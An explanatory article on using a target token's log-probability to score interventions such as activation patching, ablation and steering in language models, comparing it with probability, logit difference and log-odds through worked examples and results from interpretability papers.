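# Log-probability of a target token as a measure of causal effect in language model interventions

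## What is measured when an intervention is scored by one token's log-probability?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal computations. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change something inside a language model while it runs and observe how the output changes. The output is a long list of probabilities for what comes next in a text, so researchers need to summarize it as a single number. They often choose one possible continuation in advance and record how much the logarithm of its probability changes. For example, if switching off part of the model makes "Paris" much less probable after the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", that part probably contributed to the answer, and the drop in log-probability measures how much.

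### From a prompt to a log-probability

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text and consists of several "heads" working in parallel. A feedforward network, or MLP, then processes each position separately. Most interventions act on heads and MLPs.

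At each position, every layer reads from and adds to one vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer can remove what an earlier layer wrote only by adding its negative. Since the final vector is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much any single contribution mattered.

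After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream vector and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding. The result is one number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, written z(i) for token i. Logits have no natural zero: as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, adding 1 to all of them would leave the output unchanged. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total over the whole vocabulary:

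p(t) = exp z(t) / Σ exp z(i)

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives the quantity that the experimenter reads off:

log p(t) = z(t) − log Σ exp z(i)

A token's log-probability is its own score minus the log-normaliser, which is the same for every token and depends on all the scores, including those of tokens not being measured. The log-probability is at most zero, which corresponds to certainty. It is measured in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.72.

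A transformer computes logits at every position of the prompt, but experimenters use those at the last position because the prompt already contains the next token everywhere else. Attention in these models only runs backwards, so the vector at position N can hold information only about tokens 1 to N, and the model is trained to predict token N+1 from it. At "Eiffel", for example, the model predicts the next token, but the prompt already has "Tower" there. At the last position, the prediction is the model's distribution over the first token of its reply. To produce text, a program would pick a token from this distribution, append it to the prompt and run the model again, but an experimenter who wants log p("Paris") can read it from the distribution without generating anything.

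With chat models, the prompt usually ends in formatting markers that come after the user's last word and open the assistant's turn. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between near-term and long-term options. At the first of the four formatting tokens that mark the change of turn, the internal states that led to the two choices overlapped heavily, but by the fourth they had separated cleanly. The result covers one model on one financial task, but in that case the choice formed just before the reply began, where a readout at the final prompt position would detect it.

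### Patching, ablation and steering

Interventions change a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes during a run, and the later layers then use the changed values. The model's weights stay the same.

Activation patching overwrites activations in one run with activations from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023) set out the usual recipe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*:

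1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

If "Paris" becomes more probable in the third run than in the second, the patched component carries some of the information that distinguishes the tower from the Colosseum. Researchers repeat the third run for each head or MLP of interest to map the components that matter. The replacement words should have the same number of tokens as the originals so that positions in the two prompts line up.

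Patching can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this "noising" and the reverse "denoising", and they stress that the two aren't symmetric. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose component C produces the answer only when A and B both send it the right signal. Corrupting either A or B in a clean run breaks the answer, so noising finds both. Restoring only one of them in a corrupted run doesn't bring the answer back, because the other is still wrong, so denoising misses both. If either signal is enough for C, denoising finds both, but noising misses them because corrupting one leaves the other intact.

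Patching in either direction finds only the components that process the difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate the parts of the model that process which politician is named. It won't locate the parts that make the model predict a country's name, since a country's name fits after both prompts.

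Ablation needs only one prompt. It replaces an activation with zero or its average over a dataset. The average is a slightly more principled choice because zero has no special meaning inside the model. But either replacement can push the model into a state unlike those that occurred in training.

The score also depends on whether the code changes the component it is meant to change. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited some existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads. The code put zeros into a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together, so it removed part of many heads' contributions instead of all of one head's. Huang compared this code with a corrected version on a task where the model has to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, scoring both by the log-probability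 of the correct next word. The head effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a scaling factor that sets its strength. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common way to get the vector, which is to average the activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one average from the other. People mostly steer to change whole responses, and apply the vector at successive positions as the model generates text. Measuring the effect on the first token takes only two runs, one with steering and one without. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the answer token's logits in this way.

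### The effect, with a worked example

For any of these interventions, the effect on target token t is

effect = log p(t) with the intervention − log p(t) without it

The run without the intervention uses the same prompt. For a clean-into-corrupted patch it is the unpatched corrupted run, and for a corrupted-into-clean patch it is the unpatched clean run. A negative effect means the intervention made the target token less probable. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use the same subtraction for any single-number score of the output and give the log-probability of a target token as one example.

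Papers differ in the order of subtraction, so the sign of an effect varies. Huang subtracts the ablated log-probability from the baseline, which gives a positive number to a head that helps the model. By that convention, the five most important heads in the corrected GPT-2 experiment had a mean effect of 0.412 nats on prompts that weren't used to choose them, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. An effect of 0.412 nats means that ablating a head divided the probability of the right word by about 1.5.

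Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens. On the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it gives "Paris" a logit of 2, "Rome" 1, "London" 0 and "the" 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1. Their sum is 12.11, which has a natural logarithm of 2.49. So log p("Paris") is 2 − 2.49 = −0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61. Now suppose an ablation lowers the logit of "Paris" by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged.

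| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Rome | 1 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.48 |
| London | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.17 |
| the | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.17 |

The exponentials now add up to 5.72, the log-normaliser is 1.74, and log p("Paris") is 0 − 1.74 = −1.74. The effect is −1.25 nats, so the probability of "Paris" falls to 29% of its previous value. The log-probability fell less than the logit because the log-normaliser also fell.

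Several other measures are commonly used to score the same two runs. The logit difference is the target's logit minus that of a second token, the foil. With "Rome" as the foil, it goes from 1 to −1. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses this difference at the final prompt position, between two single-token candidate answers. The rank is the target's position when all tokens are ordered from highest logit to lowest, and "Paris" drops from first place to a tie for second. A top-k measure records only whether the target is among the k highest-scoring tokens, which for k = 1 changes from yes to no. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) includes a top-1 measure, which counts a patch as a success only if the intended token ranks first in the full vocabulary. Another measure is the change in the target's probability, which falls by 0.44 in the example. *What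 Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports changes in probability, with the model's own top prediction as the target.

### Why researchers read a single next token

The most practical reason to use the next token's log-probability is that it takes little computation. It comes from one forward pass, the single sweep through the layers that turns a prompt into logits. Scoring a written reply would take another pass for every further token and some way of grading the text. If the tokens were sampled at random, it would also take many replies to average out the randomness. Huang's main experiment covered all 144 heads in 199 seconds on one computer without a graphics processor, and a second run reproduced every saved result exactly.

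The log-probability also changes smoothly as activations change, so it has a gradient. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. Attribution patching, which Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) examine in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead uses the gradient of the log-probability, computed in one backward pass, to estimate the effects of all the components on a prompt. For each component, it multiplies the slope of the outcome with respect to the activation by the change that a patch would make to that activation. Rank can't serve as the outcome here, because it stays flat and then jumps.

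A slope gives a straight-line estimate, but the model's response is curved. In the four-token example, log p("Paris") initially rises by 0.39 nats per unit of the "Paris" logit. A straight line therefore predicts an effect of −0.78 for a drop of 2, but the true effect is −1.25. All of that error comes from the softmax, downstream of the change. Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern in real models, where the main source of error was the rest of the network's response to the patch, and curvature at the patched component itself predicted the error poorly. Zhang and colleagues measured a small sample of components exactly and used the typical error in the sample to correct the other estimates. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same amount of computation to check the largest estimates exactly. They scored effects by logit difference, so the figure may not hold for log-probability.

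A third advantage is that log-probability shows partial changes. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. The mean log-probability of the right answer was −7.44 nats, roughly a probability of 1 in 1,700, which could still rise or fall. This matters most early in an investigation, when many components may each contribute a little and none determines the answer alone.

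The target token's log-probability is the pretraining loss with the sign reversed. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the loss at each position is −log p of the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss, Jurafsky and Martin explain. An intervention that lowers the log-probability of "Paris" by 1.25 nats therefore raises the loss by 1.25 nats for a training text that continues with "Paris". The match is less exact for chat models, which are trained further with other objectives. The experimenter also has to choose the target token, whereas in pretraining it is always the next token in the text.

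## Why use the logarithm instead of the probability itself?

### Outcome measures in early work

Early causal experiments on language models mostly measured outcomes with probabilities or their ratios. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 and similar models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They gave the model a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". In their example, these were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus one, or about 92.6 in this case.

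Dividing the change in the probability ratio by its original value accounts for the ratio's wide variation between prompts, but it makes the scale asymmetric. Positive effects can be arbitrarily large, while negative effects can't go below −1. For example, changing "man" back to "nurse" scores −0.99, even though it exactly reverses the change from "nurse" to "man". The logarithm of the ratio rises by 4.5 nats with the original change and falls by 4.5 nats with the reversal.

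Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the formula to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They divided the probability of the wrong verb form by that of the right one ("confuse" by "confuses" after "The athlete"), then switched the subject between singular and plural. When the subject was next to the verb, the average effects ranged from 1,000 to 5,000, compared with less than 250 for gender bias. For a single prompt, effects of 250, 1,000 and 5,000 correspond to 5.5, 6.9 and 8.5 nats, so the gap between the two behaviours looks far smaller on a log scale.

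Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched activations between sums with different operands. Their score averages the relative changes in the probabilities of the two sums' results. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the measurement on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, they got extremely sharp peaks at a few layers and traced them to the division used to compute relative change. The right answer usually has a tiny probability in the corrupted run, and dividing by it inflates the differences between layers. For example, a rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 scores 99, and a rise from 0.00001 to 0.01 scores 999. The corresponding increases in log-probability are 4.6 and 6.9 nats.

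The inflation doesn't seem to have misled Stolfo and colleagues about where the computation happens. They reran the GPT-J analysis with differences of log-probability and found the same sites: the first-layer MLP at the operands, and attention and later MLPs at the final prompt position.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) measured effects as differences in probability. To find where GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject of the sentence, then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the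 contribution of MLPs peaked at 6.6 points and that of attention at 1.6, which is part of the evidence for their claim that MLPs in the middle layers store facts.

In the same paper, Meng and colleagues measured causal effects with raw probability but used log-probability to insert a new fact. They searched for an MLP output that maximized the log-probability of the new answer, with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions about the subject.

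### One change on three scales

If an intervention raises the target's logit by 2 and leaves all other logits unchanged, how large the effect looks depends on the scale and on the target's starting probability. The last column gives the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

| Probability before | Probability after | Rise in probability | Rise in log-probability (nats) | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
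| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.059 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.57 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2 |

Under the softmax, a small change in the target's logit changes its log-probability at a rate of 1 − p and its probability at a rate of p(1 − p), where p is the target's probability. The rate for probability is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at both ends. Taking the logarithm removes the factor p, so log-probability changes almost one for one with the logit when p is near zero. The factor 1 − p remains, so log-probability still saturates when p is near one.

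Because of saturation, log-probability also understates the first part of a drop in the target's logit. Suppose a model gives the target a probability of 0.99, and two heads each add 4.6 to its logit. Ablating either head lowers the probability to 0.5, a drop of 0.68 nats in log-probability. Ablating both lowers it to 0.01, a drop of 4.60 nats, which is more than three times the sum of the two separate effects. The heads don't interact in this example. Each looks weak on its own because log-probability changes little with the logit when the probability is near 1. This is a concern for ablation studies, since researchers tend to pick prompts that the model answers confidently.

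Whether saturation is a fault depends on what the experimenter wants to know. A model that moves from 99% to 99.9999% writes almost the same text, so a measure of behaviour should barely change. At the bottom of the scale, the logarithm exaggerates small changes in behaviour. Going from one in 100 million to one in a million counts as 4.6 nats, although a reader would almost never see the token in either case. Probability is therefore the better guide to how often the model will produce the token, but logarithmic scales are better for studying mechanisms, because components add to the residual stream and so shift the logits.

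### The case for log-odds

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, argue for log-odds because they stay sensitive at both ends. Dividing the target's probability by the probability of everything else cancels the softmax denominator:

p(t) / (1 − p(t)) = exp z(t) / Σ exp z(i), summing over every token except t

The target's logit now appears only in the numerator, so adding c to it adds exactly c to the log-odds, whatever the target's initial probability. In the four-token example, lowering the logit of "Paris" by 2 lowers its log-probability by 1.25 nats and its log-odds by 2. Changes to other tokens' logits still change the log-odds.

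The paper's example is a rise in the target token's probability from 99% to 99.9999%. With the other logits fixed, this requires the target's logit to increase by 9.22, so the model's activations must change considerably. Yet probability rises by less than one percentage point, and log-probability rises by only 0.01 nats. For the corresponding fall from 1% to 0.0001%, probability again changes by less than one percentage point, but log-probability falls by 9.21 nats.

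Wang and colleagues had a practical reason to care about the upper end of the probability scale. They told Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat to complete a factual statement truthfully without saying a forbidden word, which was sometimes the right answer. They split the model's final residual stream vector into 1,057 components and copied each one from a run where the right answer was forbidden into a run where a wrong answer was forbidden. About 35 components were enough to reproduce the full suppression of the right answer.

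The dataset included only facts for which the model gave the right answer a probability above 50% when allowed to say it. Many single-component effects were therefore measured from high starting probabilities. If the starting probability is 0.963, for example, a component that lowers the target's logit by 1 reduces its log-probability by only 0.06 nats.

One of their follow-up experiments shows how much the choice between probability and log-probability can matter. Llama-2 completed "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California" 96.3% of the time when the forbidden word was "floor". Describing the assistant as "from California" in the instructions cut this to 17.7%, because heads that normally suppress the forbidden word suppressed "California" instead. The researchers then restored the most important components, a few at a time, from the run without the added words. The other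 columns are calculated from the probabilities they report.

| Restored so far | Probability | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability (nats) | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.177 | | | |
| Top suppressor head | 0.373 | 0.196 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Top three suppressor heads | 0.599 | 0.226 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Top three heads and top four MLPs | 0.943 | 0.344 | 0.45 | 2.40 |

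The single head had the largest effect on log-probability, and the four MLPs had the smallest. Measured by log-odds, the MLPs' effect was more than twice the head's. The MLPs were restored last, when "California" was already the more likely outcome and its log-probability had little room to rise. Restoring the components in another order could change all three columns, so the table doesn't establish which component matters most. It shows that saturation can reverse a ranking at ordinary probabilities, well below 99%.

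Wang and colleagues also give a statistical reason for their choice. If the components were independent pieces of evidence about the answer, their contributions to the log-odds would add up. They tested this by comparing the sum of the components' individual effects with the effect of patching the same components together. The two were close for small sets, but for larger sets the joint effect exceeded the sum. So log-odds remove the curvature that comes from the target's own probability, but they can't make a whole network additive.

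### What raw probability missed in patching experiments

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the outcome measure changes the conclusions of activation patching. They mainly compared probability with the logit difference, which they recommend. In one experiment, they revisited the claim about factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts like the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum pair. They restored clean MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at a time, at each token position, and summed the effects over all layers. Then they divided the total at the last token of the subject by the total at its middle tokens.

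| How the prompt was corrupted | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject swapped in | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token has a clearly larger effect than the other tokens when the effect is measured by probability, as Meng and colleagues also found. With logit difference, its effect is only slightly larger than the others' after a swap, and smaller than that of the middle tokens after noise. How sharply factual recall seems to concentrate at that token therefore depends partly on the measure.

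Zhang and Nanda did not test log-probability, but we can estimate how it would have behaved from the softmax. If a target has a probability of 0.001 in the corrupted run, and two patches raise its logit by 1 and by 4, its probability rises by 0.0017 and 0.051, so the stronger patch appears to have 30 times the effect. Log-probability rises by 1.00 and 3.95 nats, close to the actual four-to-one ratio of the logit increases. Log-probability therefore mostly avoids the exaggeration of the strongest effects that occurs with raw probability when the target starts out improbable. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the log-probability ratios would probably have been closer to those for logit difference, but they can't be calculated from the published figures because logit difference also depends on the foil.

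Zhang and Nanda's other main experiment tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Given a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found two "negative" heads that make the right name less likely. To corrupt the prompt, Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then patched in each head's clean output and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over heads.

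Logit difference detected both negative heads, but probability missed head 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero). Patching that head lowered the probability of "Mary" by 0.022. To count as negative, a head needed an effect of −0.027 or lower, which was two standard deviations (0.015 each) below the average effect of 0.003. But the corrupted run gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, and a probability can't fall below zero, so even the largest possible average drop would barely have met the threshold.

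On the log scale, the fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 is a loss of 1.3 nats, while a rise of the same size, from 0.03 to 0.052, is a gain of only 0.55. These figures are approximate because they treat the averages as if they came from one prompt. Log-probability has no floor, so using it would remove the specific obstacle that hid head 11.10. Whether the head would then have passed the two-standard-deviation test also depends on the spread of the other heads' log-probability effects, which the paper doesn't report.

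Zhang and Nanda also tried a harsher corruption, replacing the three names in the sentence with unrelated ones, which lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. They could still detect both negative heads with logit difference, but neither with probability, because no head could lower the probability by more than 0.0005. A head that halves the target's probability lowers its log-probability by 0.69 nats, whether the probability starts at 0.5 or 0.0005.

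### Direct and indirect effects

Whether effects add up also depends on the choice of scale. Vig and colleagues took their framework from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for working out how a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which may then affect the disease. In a language model, the cause is a change of prompt and the mediator is a component such as a neuron or head. The indirect effect passes through that component, and the direct effect passes through all other routes.

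Four runs are enough to separate them. L(a, b) is the target's log-probability when the model runs on prompt a and the component is set to its value from prompt b. The values in this table are made up.

| | Component's value from the corrupted run | Component's value from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | −7 | −5 |
| Clean prompt | −6 | −1 |

The total effect of going from the corrupted prompt to the clean one is −1 − (−7) = 6 nats. Now make the change in two steps. Changing the prompt while holding the component at its corrupted value gives the direct effect, −6 − (−7) = 1. Then letting the component take its clean value gives what statisticians call the total indirect effect, −1 − (−6) = 5. The two add up to 6, and they always will:

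[L(clean, corrupted) − L(corrupted, corrupted)] + [L(clean, clean) − L(clean, corrupted)] = L(clean, clean) − L(corrupted, corrupted)

The intermediate run appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and the sum telescopes. This argument uses only subtraction, so it holds for any model, however nonlinear, and for differences in probability, log-probability or log-odds.

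The component can also be changed first. Giving it its clean value on the corrupted prompt adds 2 nats, and then changing the rest of the prompt adds 4. The total is still 6, but the component's share drops from 5 to 2. These two orders correspond to the two directions of activation patching. Denoising measures the 2 nats, and noising measures the 5 with the sign reversed. The difference of 3 is the interaction, since this component adds more when the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt. Meng and colleagues used denoising, so their 8.7 points out of 18.6 is the share for a component that is changed first. Noising the same state could have given a different share.

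Vig and colleagues added the first step of each route, which in this example gives 1 + 2 = 3 instead of the total, 6. This sum equals the total only if the component has the same effect on both prompts. That condition roughly held for attention heads in GPT-2 small. When Vig and colleagues plotted one side of the required equation against the other, the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variation. The condition may not hold for other components or tasks.

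If an effect is defined as a ratio minus one, the direct and indirect effects generally don't add up to the total effect, even when both steps are taken along the same route. Suppose the ratio of "he" to "she" goes from 0.1 to 0.2 in the direct step and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the indirect step. The separate effects are 1 and 4, but the total effect is 9. Ratios multiply, so the total equals the sum of the two effects plus their product. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the direct effect of 0.69 nats and the indirect effect of 1.61 nats add up exactly to the total of 2.30 nats.

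In GPT-2 small, the effects of single neurons added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3, and Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons work synergistically. On their scale, however, neurons look synergistic even if their effects only multiply. Ten neurons that each multiply the ratio by 1.5 have separate effects of 0.5, which sum to 5, but a joint effect of 56.7. On a log scale, an average effect of 112.3 corresponds to at most 4.7 nats, since an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. This is close to 4.0, so much of the apparent synergy could come from the scale. In GPT-2 large, the sum is 2.1 and the joint effect is at most 4.6 nats, so real interaction could explain more of the difference.

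*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the mediation framework on log-odds so that the total effect would split exactly into its components. Because of distributivity, "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, whereas "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" leaves open whether they pushed it together. The researchers gave six models pairs of sentences and recorded the log-odds that the first sentence did not imply the second. They defined the effect as the change in those log-odds when an ambiguous verb phrase replaces a distributive one. The same arithmetic applies to next-token prediction, although the outcome in this study is a classifier's label.

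Five of the six models labelled every ambiguous pair as an implication, and the sixth labelled almost every one that way, so their final answers showed little or no sensitivity to the distinction. The log-odds still moved in the right direction in every model except the smallest, where the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The largest average effect, in DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, was 0.86, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. A single neuron in that model had an average indirect effect of 0.67. Because Ban and colleagues used the total indirect effect, the remaining 0.18 (calculated before rounding) is exactly the direct effect. This splits the effect between that neuron and everything else, but other neurons' indirect effects may overlap with that neuron's, so the indirect effects of all the neurons needn't add up to 0.86.

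## What besides the target's own logit moves its log-probability?

Because a token's log-probability is its logit minus the log-normaliser, an intervention can change it in two ways:

change in log p(t) = change in z(t) − change in the log-normaliser

The target's log-probability can therefore move even when its own logit doesn't. If p(i) is the probability of token i before the intervention and Δz(i) is the change in its logit, then

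change in the log-normaliser = log Σ p(i) exp Δz(i)

A modest change to another token's logit affects the target's log-probability roughly in proportion to the other token's probability, so a change that matters for a likely token has almost no effect for a one-in-a-million token.

### Five changes to the same four logits

In the four-token example, the logits were 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Rome" and 0 for both "London" and "the", so "Paris" had a probability of 0.61. The table shows how five interventions would change the main measures.

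| Intervention | Logit of "Paris" | Log-normaliser | Log-probability of "Paris" (nats) | Paris–Rome logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise "Paris" by 1 | +1 | +0.72 | +0.28 | +1 |
| Raise all three cities by 1 | +1 | +0.95 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Lower "Rome" by 1 | 0 | −0.15 | +0.15 | +1 |
| Raise every logit by 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Halve every logit | −1 | −0.64 | −0.36 | −0.5 |

The raw logit of "Paris" rises by 1 whether the intervention adds 1 to the logit of "Paris" alone, of every city, or of every token in the vocabulary. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda call raw logits "somewhat unprincipled", though they find that raw logits tend to work in practice.

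Log-probability doesn't change when all logits shift by the same amount, but it does change when other tokens' logits move relative to the target's. The log-probability of "Paris" rises when the model raises the logit of "Paris" and also when it lowers the logit of "Rome", and these probably involve different mechanisms. A rise also doesn't show whether a component favours "Paris" or cities in general. Raising the logits of all the cities adds only 0.05 nats here because cities already hold 92% of the probability. If they held 10%, the same change would add 0.84 nats.

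Suppressing a rival token can raise the target's log-probability substantially. Removing a rival with probability q raises it by −log(1 − q), which is 0.25 nats for "Rome" in the example. If a corrupted prompt gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9, removing it raises the log-probability of "Paris" by 2.3 nats. When researchers patch clean activations into a corrupted run, the wrong answer is often the most likely token beforehand, so a component that only suppresses the wrong answer can score as well as one that supplies the right answer.

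An easy check is to record the target's logit next to its log-probability. If the log-probability rises by 2.3 nats and the logit hasn't moved, the gain came from a drop in the other tokens' logits. The check only works if the logits have a fixed baseline.

### Centred logits

The usual way to fix the baseline is to subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary from each logit. In the example, the average is 0.75, so "Paris" has a centred logit of 1.25. Adding 1 to every logit doesn't change this value.

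*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used centred logits to study factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model. The study replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured the change in the centred logit of the model's original top token at the final prompt position.

Centring only partly solves this, because the average weights all tokens equally, whereas the log-normaliser weights them by probability. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so raising the logits of "Paris" and two other cities by 1 raises the average by only 0.00006. The centred logit of "Paris" therefore still rises by almost exactly 1, even if its probability barely changes.

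Centred logits have a meaningful zero, but they can also change a lot while the output stays nearly the same. Suppose an intervention lowers the logits of half the vocabulary by 2, and those tokens had a combined probability of 0.1%. The average logit falls by 1, so the centred logit of "Paris" rises by 1, but its log-probability rises by only 0.0009 nats.

### Which directions in the final vector matter?

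The gradient of the log-probability shows which small changes to the final residual stream vector would affect it. Call that vector h, and let u(i) be the row of the unembedding matrix for token i. Ignoring normalisation for now, the logit z(i) is the dot product of u(i) and h. The gradient of the target's logit is then u(t). Differentiating the log-normaliser gives each token's vector multiplied by exp z(i) and divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the token's probability. So

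gradient of log p(t) = u(t) − Σ p(i) u(i)

The gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to h is the target's unembedding vector minus the probability-weighted average of all the unembedding vectors. In the example, it equals 0.39 times the vector for "Paris", minus 0.22 times the vector for "Rome" and 0.08 times each of the other two. A component that adds a small vector to h changes the log-probability by approximately the dot product of that vector with the gradient.

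The weighted average includes the target itself. Separating it from the other tokens gives

gradient of log p(t) = (1 − p(t)) × [u(t) − average of the other tokens' vectors]

where the average weights each of the other tokens by its share of the remaining probability. The expression in brackets is the gradient of the log-odds, and the factor in front of it is the source of saturation. As p(t) approaches one, the average over the whole vocabulary approaches u(t), and the subtraction leaves almost nothing.

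Attribution patching uses this gradient, so its estimate for every component is close to zero on a prompt that the model answers with near-certainty. The bracket also varies between prompts because it depends on which other tokens are likely, so a head that adds the same vector to h on two prompts with the same target can change the log-probability by different amounts.

### The final normalisation layer

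The model normalises the final vector before the unembedding. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The LLaMA models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then apply learned weights, which researchers can merge into the unembedding. This leaves a division by a scale S that grows in proportion to the vector's length, so an intervention that changes the length changes every logit.

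If the vector doubles in length but its components along the unembedding directions stay the same, every logit halves. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the distribution becomes flatter. In the four-token example, halving the logits lowers the log-probability of "Paris" by 0.36 nats, raises that of "Rome" by 0.14 and raises that of "London" by 0.64. A slight proportional shrinkage of the logits lowers the target's log-probability if its logit is above their probability-weighted average, and raises it if it is below. An unlikely target's logit is usually below that average, so a patch that only makes a corrupted run less confident can look as if it has partly restored the right answer.

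Normalisation can also hide part of an ablation's effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, consider a head whose output goes straight to the final vector. If ablating it changes the scale from S to S′, then

change in the target's logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the target's centred logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Centring matters here because the first term depends on the original logit, and a raw logit has an arbitrary zero.

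Rushing and Nanda checked the direction of the change on a million tokens of text, using a last-layer head in Pythia-160M that they chose because it shows the effect well. They looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, 98.75% when they replaced it with its average output, and 100% when they replaced it with zero. They think this happens because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter.

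This is one form of self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for an ablated component. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the top token. Later MLPs also suppressed that token less. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the change of scale could account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from ignoring changes in the scale S. A common shortcut, direct logit attribution, multiplies a component's output by the unembedding while holding S fixed. They compared this with subtracting that output from the final vector and recomputing S. Across the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to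 66%).

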